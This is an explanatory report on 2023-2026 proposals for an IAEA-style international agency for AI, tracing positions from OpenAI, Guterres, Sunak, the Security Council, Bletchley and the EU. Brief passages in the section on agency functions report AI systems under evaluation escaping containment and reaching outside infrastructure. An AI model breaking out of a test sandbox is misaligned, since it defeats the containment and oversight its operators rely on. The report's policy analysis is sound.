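# Government, company and UN positions on an IAEA-style agency for AI, 2023 to 2026

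## What an IAEA-style agency would do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that helps states use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not turn nuclear material into weapons. Since 2023, company leaders, heads of government and UN officials have argued over whether frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) needs a similar agency. They have used the phrase "an IAEA for AI" for bodies with very different powers, from a panel of scientists to an inspectorate that could stop a company from training a model.

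### The agency and its safeguards

States created the agency by a treaty of their own, the IAEA Statute, which they concluded in October 1956 and which took effect in 1957. It gives the agency three main jobs. One is promotion: the agency assists research, arranges for members to supply each other with materials and equipment, and encourages the training of scientists. It also writes safety standards to protect health and property. And it applies safeguards, a system of records, declarations and inspections through which its staff account for nuclear material. (In AI the word "safeguards" usually means the technical protections around a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon.)

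Under its Statute, the IAEA can apply safeguards only to projects it assists and to activities that states ask it to cover. Where safeguards apply, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need, and to the people who handle the material. An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board tells the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for supplied materials back, and the members together can suspend a persistent violator's privileges.

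*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, reports that the IAEA's 35-member Board can escalate a case to the UN Security Council but has no authority to act against a state directly.

### The non-proliferation bargain

A second treaty, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), made inspection a duty for most of the world. Its text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. In return, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it undertake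 to do so. The five promise not to pass nuclear weapons on, and all parties promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. People often describe this as a promise to disarm, although the treaty sets no date for it. Only the states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, and some developing states object to the whole model because of this imbalance.

States make promises in the NPT, and the IAEA checks whether they keep them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a mechanism to pause AI development, describes the two as parts of one system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats them as institutions that governments could copy separately. The distinction matters because verification means that an outside body checks whether a state or company is doing what it promised, so a minister who asks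 only for an agency has not yet said what rules it would check.

### Seven functions, from weakest to strongest

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. Its interim report that December listed fifteen tasks for international governance, with a rough estimate of how long each would take to set up. Scientific assessment would take 6 to 12 months and standard setting 12 to 24. Verification, enforcement and an emergency capacity that included "off-switches" would take 36 months.

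The list below condenses the main proposals into seven functions and ranks them by how much control a state or company would give up.

1. Assessing evidence. Scientists review what researchers know about a risk and publish it, and nobody is obliged to act. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a commission of this sort, modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The UN now has one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In September 2026 it released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, as the Emirati news agency WAM reported in WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

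2. Convening states. The body calls governments together. Suppose states agree in advance that a model able to break into well-defended networks without human help crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a duty or a meeting. A developer's tests then show that its new model can do this, and the body summons its members within two weeks. What they decide is still up to them.

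3. Setting standards. The body writes common rules for developers, and states decide whether to make them law. One rule might cover how to seal off the computers on which a company tests a model's hacking skills. The AI company Anthropic reported a failure of exactly this kind: systems under evaluation reached outside computers after a configuration error gave them internet access, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* A standard could require a second person to check the network before the test begins.

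4. Collecting incident reports. Developers or governments must tell the body when something goes badly wrong. In July 2026, Biometric Update recounts, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under a reporting scheme OpenAI would have had to notify the body within a fixed time, and the body could have warned other developers running similar tests.

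5. Testing models. Evaluators who answer to the body get access to a model before release. They might check whether it gives usable help with making a pathogen, then compare their result with what the developer claimed. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, already do work of this kind, so the question for an international agency is whether it tests models itself or relies on them.

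6. Inspecting sites. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and compare the logs of a training run with what the operator declared. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) outlines a lighter version in which hardware on the chips certifies compliance and auditors step in when someone disputes the result.

7. Restricting or halting development. The body orders a developer to stop a training run, hold back a release or withdraw a model. A national government has come close to this. In June 2026, again according to Biometric Update, a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. An international body with this function could issue such an order to a developer in any member state.

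The functions are ranked by authority, not usefulness. An agency with a stronger function does not necessarily perform the weaker ones. For example, an inspectorate does not have to publish scientific reviews.

The IAEA sets standards and inspects sites, but it has no general power to halt a state's nuclear programme; it can withdraw its own help and report the state to others. An agency able to stop a training run would therefore need more power than the IAEA has. OpenAI's proposal of May 2023 was closer to this stronger kind of agency, since it described an IAEA-like body that could impose limits on AI, as the Ukrainian outlet Babel noted.

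The IAEA also helps its members use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. For a country with no frontier developer, similar help with AI may be the main attraction of an AI agency. The UN Advisory Body's final report, published in September 2024, listed cooperation on peaceful uses of AI among the possible functions of an agency, alongside standards, monitoring, incident investigation and verification.

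### Why "supports an IAEA for AI" is ambiguous

Guterres said in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA. A month later, according to the UN's account of his remarks, he welcomed calls for a new UN entity and named the IAEA as one of several models for it. Neither remark makes clear whether he wanted inspectors. Proposals from business leaders are also unclear on this point. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that by the summer of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had backed a "global standards body" and Bill Gates "a new global organization for AI". Amodei's phrase does indicate that the body would deal with standards.

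Official texts can be just as hard to classify. On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement signed by 22 leaders and published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release, and governments and regional organisations to share reports of serious incidents. It then asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" with three tasks: standards, verification, and meetings of states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The institution would "enable" verification, which could mean sending its own inspectors or only approving national testers. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, nevertheless compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as the Turkish outlet Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*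 (2026).

Three labels help to keep such positions apart.

- To endorse an IAEA-style agency is to back an international body with powers to verify, whether by testing models or by inspecting sites.
- To qualify is to back something less: weaker functions, a later date, or a membership narrower than the world's states, such as a group of allies.
- To oppose is to reject an international body with authority over states or companies.

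The positions that are hard to classify fall between the second and third. A government that supports a scientific panel has qualified the idea if it says nothing about stronger powers, but opposes it if it adds that no international body may ever have authority over its companies.

Each label describes what someone said on a given date, because several of the people involved have changed their positions. The Advisory Body declined to recommend an agency in 2024, but one of its members, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, said of its report that "it's not saying that we would never need something like that", according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. That is a qualified position. A signature under the word "explore" is also qualified when taken alone, since it commits the signatory to a study. A signatory who has also called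 for inspectors in speeches counts as endorsing an agency.

An invented example shows how the sorting works. A technology minister tells a summit: "My government supports an IAEA for AI. It should bring the best scientists together, keep a register of serious incidents and host a meeting of ministers every year. Our national institute will keep testing models. Inspections are a matter for the next decade."

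The minister has asked for an agency that gathers evidence, collects incident reports and convenes meetings. She wants testing to stay in her own country and inspection to wait, and she doesn't mention standards or a power to halt development. Despite her first sentence, she has qualified the idea, on both functions and timing. If she had said that the agency's own staff must test every model above an agreed threshold before release, she would have endorsed it, even without inspections or a power to halt anything. If she had kept the scientists and the yearly meeting but ruled out any outside authority over her country's developers, her position would be "oppose".

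### Who could create such a body

When Guterres spoke in favour of an AI agency in June 2023, he added that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations", as MalaysiaNow (2023) reported. A Secretary-General can appoint advisers, host meetings and press governments to act. In November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to agree within the next year on a framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

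The two main ways to create such an agency are a treaty and a resolution of the UN General Assembly. States created the IAEA by treaty. Its Statute could take effect only after eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so the agency could not start without some of the leading powers of the day. The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel by resolution in 2025. A resolution is quicker because no parliament has to ratify it, but the Assembly can generally only recommend action to states. A body created this way could publish assessments, host talks and collect reports that states choose to send. To enter a data centre, it would need the host country's consent, which a treaty can secure in advance.

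A smaller group of governments could also act without a treaty. The 2024 United Nations report cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. The Task Force has no founding treaty and relies on peer review and the damage to a country's reputation if it fails a review. A similar body for AI could begin with a few members. A government that preferred such a body to a universal agency would count as qualifying the idea.

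The September 2026 statement does not start any of these processes. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement does not create an agency or set capability thresholds, and that governments would still have to negotiate both.

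## The first proposals and answers, May to July 2023

The comparison with the IAEA reached national politics on 16 May 2023, when a subcommittee of the US Senate questioned Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The subcommittee also questioned Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had already suggested an international AI agency in an essay for *The Economist*. Within ten weeks the UN Secretary-General had welcomed the idea and Russia had rejected it.

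### Altman at the Senate

Altman's opening statement was mostly about American rules. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, he suggested that the US government might require licences and tests for models above a threshold of capability. He mentioned global coordination only as something to examine. The IAEA came up later, after Senator Dick Durbin pointed out that even a great American agency would have no control over AI from abroad and asked how an international authority could get the power to regulate everyone fairly.

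Marcus answered first. He said the diplomacy was "over my pay grade", but argued that companies had a commercial reason to cooperate, because large models are expensive to train and no developer wants to train a separate one to suit the rules of each of 190 countries.

Altman then added that he thought the United States should lead and act first, but that rules would need to be global to work, and he cited the IAEA as a precedent. He admitted that the idea sounded naive, but argued that the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because few chips are good enough to train these models and it has power over the companies involved.

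In Altman's sketch, one government writes the standards and its control over the supply chain leads other governments to join, whereas the IAEA started with a treaty. Setting standards was the only function he clearly asked for at the global level, since he had discussed licences as a matter for the US government. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) summarised his testimony more broadly, as a proposal for a US or global agency that would license the most powerful systems.

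Montgomery, speaking for IBM, instead asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Under that approach, an international body would have no capability threshold to enforce.

### OpenAI's proposal of 22 May

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a fuller plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as future systems far more capable than artificial general intelligence, the industry's term for AI that can match people at most tasks. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They wrote that the world would "eventually" need something like an IAEA for superintelligence projects.

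OpenAI's plan would place any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, under an international authority. Computing power is easier to check in advance than capability, because a developer cannot be sure what a model can do until it exists, whereas a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use, and said this gave "some hope" that the plan could work in practice.

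The authority could inspect systems, require audits and test whether a system met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely a developer deployed a system and set the level of security around it.

Suppose a company buys enough chips for a training run above the threshold. The authority learns of the project from the purchase and the electricity bill. Its inspectors examine the system, auditors check the company's records, and evaluators test the finished model and find that it gives too much help with cyberattacks. The authority could then limit the model to a small group of users, or require tighter security for its files, before the company releases it more widely.

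This passage covers standards, testing, inspection and part of the strongest function, restricting development. In a separate passage, OpenAI went further and suggested that a collective agreement, backed by the new organisation, could limit how fast frontier capability grew each year. To enforce that limit, the organisation might have to hold back a model that had passed every safety test. The agreement was one of two ways OpenAI suggested to coordinate the leading developers. The other was a joint project, set up by major governments, that many existing efforts would join.

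OpenAI did not ask for an agency with the weaker functions of reviewing evidence and collecting incident reports. It also did not propose anything like the IAEA's help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, so a country with no frontier developer would have gained protection from the agency but no technology.

The agency would focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. Before the agency acted, companies could voluntarily adopt parts of what it might one day require, and individual countries could then put those requirements into effect.

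OpenAI set no dates for these steps and no figure for the threshold. It also did not explain how states would agree to the authority's powers or what would happen if one refused, which left Durbin's question unanswered. The proposal still amounts to an endorsement of an IAEA-style agency because it includes powers to inspect and test.

Altman repeated the comparison in Abu Dhabi on 6 June. He described the IAEA as a case where the world had recognised a very dangerous technology and agreed on guard rails for it. He hoped the United Arab Emirates could help bring countries together on AI.

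### Guterres's answer of 12 June

Guterres gave his first answer at a press briefing about disinformation on digital platforms. A reporter asked whether the UN should use its power to convene governments on AI, and he replied that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA. Asked to expand, he repeated that the decision belonged to member states and said he liked the model because the IAEA was a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" and had some regulatory functions, "even if limited", according to the UN transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*.

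Those reasons support a body that assesses evidence and sets standards at least as well as they support one that inspects data centres. Later in the briefing Guterres argued that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, because norms agreed today "will probably be outdated tomorrow". He preferred that governments, companies and others continually revise codes of conduct and other non-binding norms. Inspectors need settled rules to check against, so this preference is in tension with the agency he had just welcomed.

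Altman had recently attended a meeting of the UN's senior managers. Guterres noted that the people leading AI development were the first to ask for regulation, but said it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean". He also warned that talk of future catastrophe should not distract governments from the harm digital platforms were already doing. For the time being, he promised to use his own authority to set up a scientific advisory board in the next few days and the Advisory Body on AI after September.

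VOA's *UN Chief Considering Watchdog Agency for AI* reported that on the same day Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said regulation would ultimately have to govern the licensing and use of AI. She did not call for an agency, but she said that the United States could talk to its adversaries about nuclear weapons and should probably do the same about AI.

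### What Sunak's government said

Many press reports from June 2023 describe the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, as proposing a London-based IAEA for AI. The official statements are more cautious.

On 3 June, *The Times* reported that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the IAEA, according to Eastern Mirror. An unnamed minister called Britain "the best place" for any new body because so many leading companies had a strong presence there. The plans were at an early stage. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* reported that Sunak "harbors hopes" of a global watchdog in London. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* listed a watchdog, a summit and an international research body as the three parts of a plan he would take to Washington.

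The UK government's official announcement of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, promised a meeting that autumn, which became the Bletchley summit, but did not mention an agency. It said that Sunak would stress the need for "likeminded allies and companies" to develop an international framework. Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator* reported that an unnamed ally of Sunak had similarly told the *Financial Times* that a joint approach and "international alignment" came first.

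Sunak came closest to publicly backing such an agency at London Tech Week on 12 June. *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI*, which the UK government released in advance, said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". That could mean the seat of an international regulator or a national institute whose methods other countries copy.

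President Joe Biden's support was just as general. After their meeting on 8 June, he said that the United States was looking to Britain to "lead the effort", as LBC's *US looking to UK to lead the effort on AI regulation talks* (2023) reported. Critics cited by Bloomberg doubted that Britain had the influence to do so, pointing out that it had left the EU and had not been at the May meeting in Sweden where American and EU officials discussed AI rules.

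In his official statements, Sunak backed two of the weaker functions, convening governments and working towards common standards, and he wanted to start with allies. Reports of a London watchdog came from anonymous briefings about an idea under consideration.

### The Security Council's first debate on AI

Britain used its July presidency of the UN Security Council to call the Council's first debate on AI, held on 18 July. In the verbatim record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Guterres is the only speaker who names the IAEA. The table groups the main speakers by the functions they asked for, whether or not they wanted a new body to perform them.

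| Speaker | Functions supported | View of a new international body |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres | Assessing evidence; monitoring of an unspecified kind | In favour |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | Testing models, by governments | None stated |
| Britain | Convening | None stated |
| United States | Convening; voluntary standards | None stated |
| China | Convening; standards by broad consensus | Wanted an "international mechanism" open to all; no view on Guterres's proposal |
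| Russia | Talks between sovereign states | Opposed to any supranational oversight body |
| Mozambique | Monitoring under a treaty, on one condition | None stated |
| Gabon | Common rules with "control mechanisms" | Wanted the UN as guarantor |
| Ecuador | Legally binding rules | None stated |
| Brazil and Ghana | Convening all UN members | None stated |
| United Arab Emirates | Commonly agreed rules, lightly applied | None stated |

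Guterres was more specific than he had been in June. His models for a new UN entity were the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN's climate panel. The entity would collect expertise for governments that lacked it and support research on AI for development. It would also run "internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", though he did not say whether it would monitor companies, states or only the progress of the technology.

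He also said AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material because powerful models were already widely available, AI tools could cross borders "while leaving very little trace", and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. The difficulty of tracing AI tools across borders is a problem for OpenAI's plan, because an authority that tracks chips and electricity can find a large training run but learns much less about where copies of the finished model go.

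Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that governments could not leave AI development to private companies, and he proposed testing as the remedy. He said there were no standards or best practices at the time for testing frontier systems for misuse or safety, so companies knew far more about their products than the governments trying to oversee them. He expected any approach to fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" that had no good measurements behind them. He also warned that governments that did not invest in testing risked regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Clark neither endorsed nor rejected an agency, but his argument implies that one opened in 2023 would have had no reliable test to apply.

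The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, set out four principles (AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient) and said that Britain would build on the existing work of bodies such as UNESCO, the OECD and the G7. The only new step he announced was the coming summit. He did not mention a global watchdog, though *The Times* had reported the plan for one six weeks earlier.

Jeffrey DeLaurentis, speaking for the United States, described voluntary guidelines for managing AI risks, a White House meeting with leading companies in May and a proposed declaration on the military use of AI. He welcomed more discussion in the Council. He did not respond to Guterres's proposal for a new entity, so his remarks do not show whether the United States supported it in July 2023.

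China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN and said that many of Guterres's proposals "deserve our study". He wanted humanity to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments", which sounds like the power to halt development. But he did not say who would hold that power, and he also wanted countries to set up governance systems suited to their own conditions. He was firmest about membership, accusing certain unnamed developed countries of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technology. The same complaint could be made about a framework drawn up by Sunak's "likeminded allies".

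Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, gave the only outright refusal. "We are opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI," he said, and he also rejected applying one country's norms beyond its borders. He doubted that the Security Council was the right place to discuss AI, arguing that nobody had yet shown a clear link between AI and threats to peace. He wanted experts to identify the risks first, in the specialised forums that already existed, and said this was "likely to take years".

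Polyanskiy said that states should lead in regulating AI, because governments had lagged behind private companies for too long, and that the industry's own rules should comply with national law. He accepted that universal agreements were possible if sovereign states negotiated them as equals. Russia therefore opposed an IAEA-style agency but left room for talks and perhaps for shared rules that each state would apply at home.

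The developing countries on the Council took different positions. Mozambique came closest to calling for verification. Its delegate said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, governments should negotiate a treaty "to govern and monitor its use". This was a conditional form of OpenAI's idea. Mozambique also asked advanced countries to share technological knowledge with those in the early stages of AI development, which OpenAI had not asked for. Gabon asked the UN to develop rules with control mechanisms, and Ecuador said that ethical principles were indispensable but insufficient without a binding framework.

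Brazil and Ghana were more concerned with where the decisions would be made, and both wanted the discussion to include all UN members. Brazil also warned against treating a mostly civilian technology as a security problem. The United Arab Emirates asked for common rules "before it is too late", but also for flexible regulation that would not hold back research in emerging countries.

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, speaking in a personal capacity, made a smaller proposal. He suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI, because experts could agree more easily on scientific questions and then advise the members.

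### Other companies, and the charge of self-interest

OpenAI's proposal went further than most statements by other large developers that year. Several of them praised the British summit. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called international cooperation "essential" in the UK government's announcement, and Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK said AI would require a multilateral agreement. Neither mentioned an agency there.

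In late May Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the company's main proposal of the year, which was for national governments to license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a paper led by Google DeepMind staff, compared several possible international bodies, including one to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, but did not commit the company to any of them. In October Hassabis said that governments should begin with something like the climate panel, and that a body that audits AI systems, as the IAEA audits nuclear programmes, might follow one day.

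Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then ran the start-up Inflection AI, also took the climate panel as his model. That autumn, he and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an international panel of experts that would report to governments on AI's capabilities and risks but would not regulate anyone. Suleyman was asking for only the weakest function of an agency, while Hassabis had left the agency for later.

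Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that a nuclear-style agency would have nothing to contain, because existing systems were nowhere near human intelligence and fears of machines taking over were misplaced. He also thought regulating research would do harm. By October he was accusing leading AI companies of using talk of catastrophe to win rules that would shut out competitors, especially developers who release their models for anyone to use and modify.

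OpenAI had answered a version of this charge in its May post, which said that companies and open-source projects should remain free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* reported that Altman had also told the Senate that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. If Marcus was right about the cost of meeting 190 sets of rules, a large developer had a commercial reason to want a global regulator even if it did not want to keep rivals out.

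The exemption is only a partial answer to the charge. It would protect a university or a small firm only while its models stayed small. A rival trying to catch up with OpenAI would eventually cross the threshold and face the same audits with less money to pay for them. OpenAI would probably have faced them first, but not in 2023. It described the risks of "today's systems" as comparable to those of other internet technologies and wanted the agency to deal with far more powerful systems, so the agency would have placed no restrictions on the models OpenAI was then selling.

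## Summits and safety institutes instead of an agency, 2023 to 2024

In the eighteen months after OpenAI published its plan, Britain, the EU and the Biden administration took steps towards international oversight of AI, but none proposed an IAEA-style agency. They held summits, commissioned a scientific report and set up national institutes to test models. The EU also passed a law on AI.

### How Britain dropped the global body

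Sunak's allies suggested an AI watchdog in London early in June 2023, but ministers soon avoided the subject. On 26 June Lord Harries, a crossbench peer, asked in the House of Lords whether China had responded to Sunak's initiatives and whether the IAEA was a possible model for monitoring AI. The technology minister Viscount Camrose answered only the question about China, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2023).

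In September the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, still hoped that the summit would end with a treaty, according to LBC's *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety 'smoke alarm' at summit* (2023). A draft agenda leaked to *The Guardian* in October mentioned an "AI Safety Institute" as a possible form of international collaboration. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, played this down, writing on X that "most countries will want to develop their own capabilities in this space", particularly for testing frontier models, according to Greenberg's *Collaboration is Key to UK Gov's AI Safety Summit*. No British official came closer that autumn to giving a reason for preferring national bodies to an international one.

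On 26 October, Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that Britain would not "rush to regulate" because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also argued that developers should not be the only people testing their models, and that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security.

Sunak was arguing against early domestic legislation and did not mention an agency, but his reasons also count against one. Inspectors would have had the same trouble without settled rules, and testing whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon requires secret knowledge that a government may refuse to share with international staff. Sunak did call a "more international approach" to safety his ultimate goal, with partners working together to make sure systems were safe before release.

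His main speech and the summit documents do not explain what happened to the London watchdog. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) described the government's aims as relatively modest and its planned institute as "a long way from a global governance model".

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States and China took part, but Russia did not. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participants recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control.

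They then resolved to identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each country would develop its own policies, and all accepted that these might differ with national circumstances and laws. They also promised to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measured and limited dangerous capabilities.

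The declaration contains no capability threshold, no duty to report incidents and no means of verification. It does not mention a new institution, but refers five times to working through existing forums and initiatives. It was also not the treaty Donelan had wanted. A week later Clifford told MPs that the declaration created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

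A smaller group made a more practical agreement on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments and the EU, along with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. This agreement was also non-binding, and Clifford acknowledged that in theory a company could "walk away from it tomorrow".

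China was not in that session. Clifford told the committee that the organisers had always planned to limit it to like-minded countries, because the testing was intrusive and depended on long-standing security cooperation. He added that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it. One MP, Aaron Bell, pointed out that this could change. By the end of 2024 it had to some extent, as Western developers were downloading and adapting open models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba.

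All the countries at Bletchley, including China, backed a "State of the Science" report modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Governments nominated experts to advise Bengio's writers, who would summarise existing research without making policy recommendations. Clifford said the organisers had not left this to the UN's new Advisory Body, which only gave advice, because such processes "traditionally take a long time" and they wanted the findings ready for the next summit, six months later.

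### The British institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on the last day of the summit. The institute grew out of a taskforce that had spent four months building its first team, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the committee that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would keep funding it at that level until the end of the decade.

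The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new institute three jobs: testing advanced models, doing safety research and sharing information. The tests would examine whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, whether it could harm society, how strong its technical protections were, and whether it had abilities that might let it escape human control. The institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions about release.

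Companies gave the institute access by agreement. Clifford said the institute was not asking for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it could test with the kind of access the public would have. A model behind a chatbot could be tested through the chatbot, whereas one that anyone could download needed tests on the full model. The companies also agreed not to train later models on the testers' questions. Such testing was a sensible way to find out what criminals could do with a product, but it would miss dangers that arose inside the company before release, such as a thief copying the weights or the developer losing control of the model.

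Labour supported the institute but objected that no law backed it. In the Commons on 9 November, Labour's spokesman Matt Rodda asked what would compel new companies to join the scheme or stop existing members from leaving. Donelan replied that a law would take about a year but the next generation of models would arrive within six months, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). She accepted that Britain would "eventually have to legislate". Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models when it won the July 2024 election, but had not introduced a bill by the end of that year.

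### Europe's route through law

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made the EU's main proposal for a global body on AI in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She called for a panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, similar to the UN's climate panel, that would assess AI's risks and benefits and help governments respond quickly and together. She did not ask for it to inspect or regulate anyone. Clifford told the MPs that at Bletchley she welcomed Bengio's report as a step in the direction she had proposed.

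She went somewhat further in her speech at Bletchley, calling for safety standards accepted worldwide, reporting and follow-up of every significant incident, and an international system of alerts. These measures would cover several functions of an agency, but she did not propose a single body to perform them.

The EU took on stronger powers at home. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and at the time of Bletchley negotiators were still arguing over whether to cover general-purpose models, for which France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct. The final law, in force since August 2024, covers these models and sets stricter duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

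A Californian company that trains a model above that figure and wants to sell access to it in France must notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can ask for documents, run its own evaluation, require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and impose fines. The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them a year later.

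This is close to OpenAI's plan of May 2023, but the EU's authority depends on access to its market. If the company keeps the model out of the EU, the Commission has no authority over the model, however dangerous it may be elsewhere.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. Lord Vallance, the British science minister, said in Parallel Parliament's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that under the treaty AI must not infringe human rights, democratic processes or the rule of law. The convention applies to public bodies and to companies working for them, while each state considers how to deal with the rest of the private sector. The parties meet to review how they carry it out, but there are no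 inspectors, and states may exempt activities that protect their national security. The convention shows that Western governments would accept a binding treaty on AI, though not one that gave an outside body the right to test a frontier model.

### What the Biden administration built

The White House began with promises from companies, and no regulator checked whether the companies kept them. In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to internal and external testing of their models before release, and to protect model weights and share information about risks. Eight more companies joined in September.

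Biden's executive order of 30 October used the Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including the results of their safety tests and how they protected the weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order let the government learn of large training runs without inspectors, but gave it no general power to stop them.

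The order directed officials to lead efforts abroad towards a "strong international framework" and to encourage allies to seek similar voluntary commitments. On the same day, the G7 countries published a code of conduct as part of the Hiroshima process, which they had started in May under Japan's presidency. Under the voluntary code, developers were to test for risks throughout a model's life, report on its capabilities and limits, and share information about incidents. In 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tested a form for companies to describe what they had done to follow the code.

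Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced an American safety institute in her opening remarks at Bletchley. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticised this as promoting a domestic agenda at an international event, but Clifford told MPs that Raimondo had fully supported close collaboration. Both can be true, since the administration wanted international oversight to take the form of cooperation between national institutes.

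On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a US-proposed resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution encouraged states to develop rules for AI and help developing countries gain access to the technology. It was non-binding, excluded military uses, and created no body to set standards or check compliance.

The administration neither supported nor rejected Guterres's call for a new UN entity in any of these main texts. Its position counts as qualified because it backed meetings, voluntary standards and national testing but said nothing about an international body with stronger powers.

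### Thresholds at Seoul and a network of institutes

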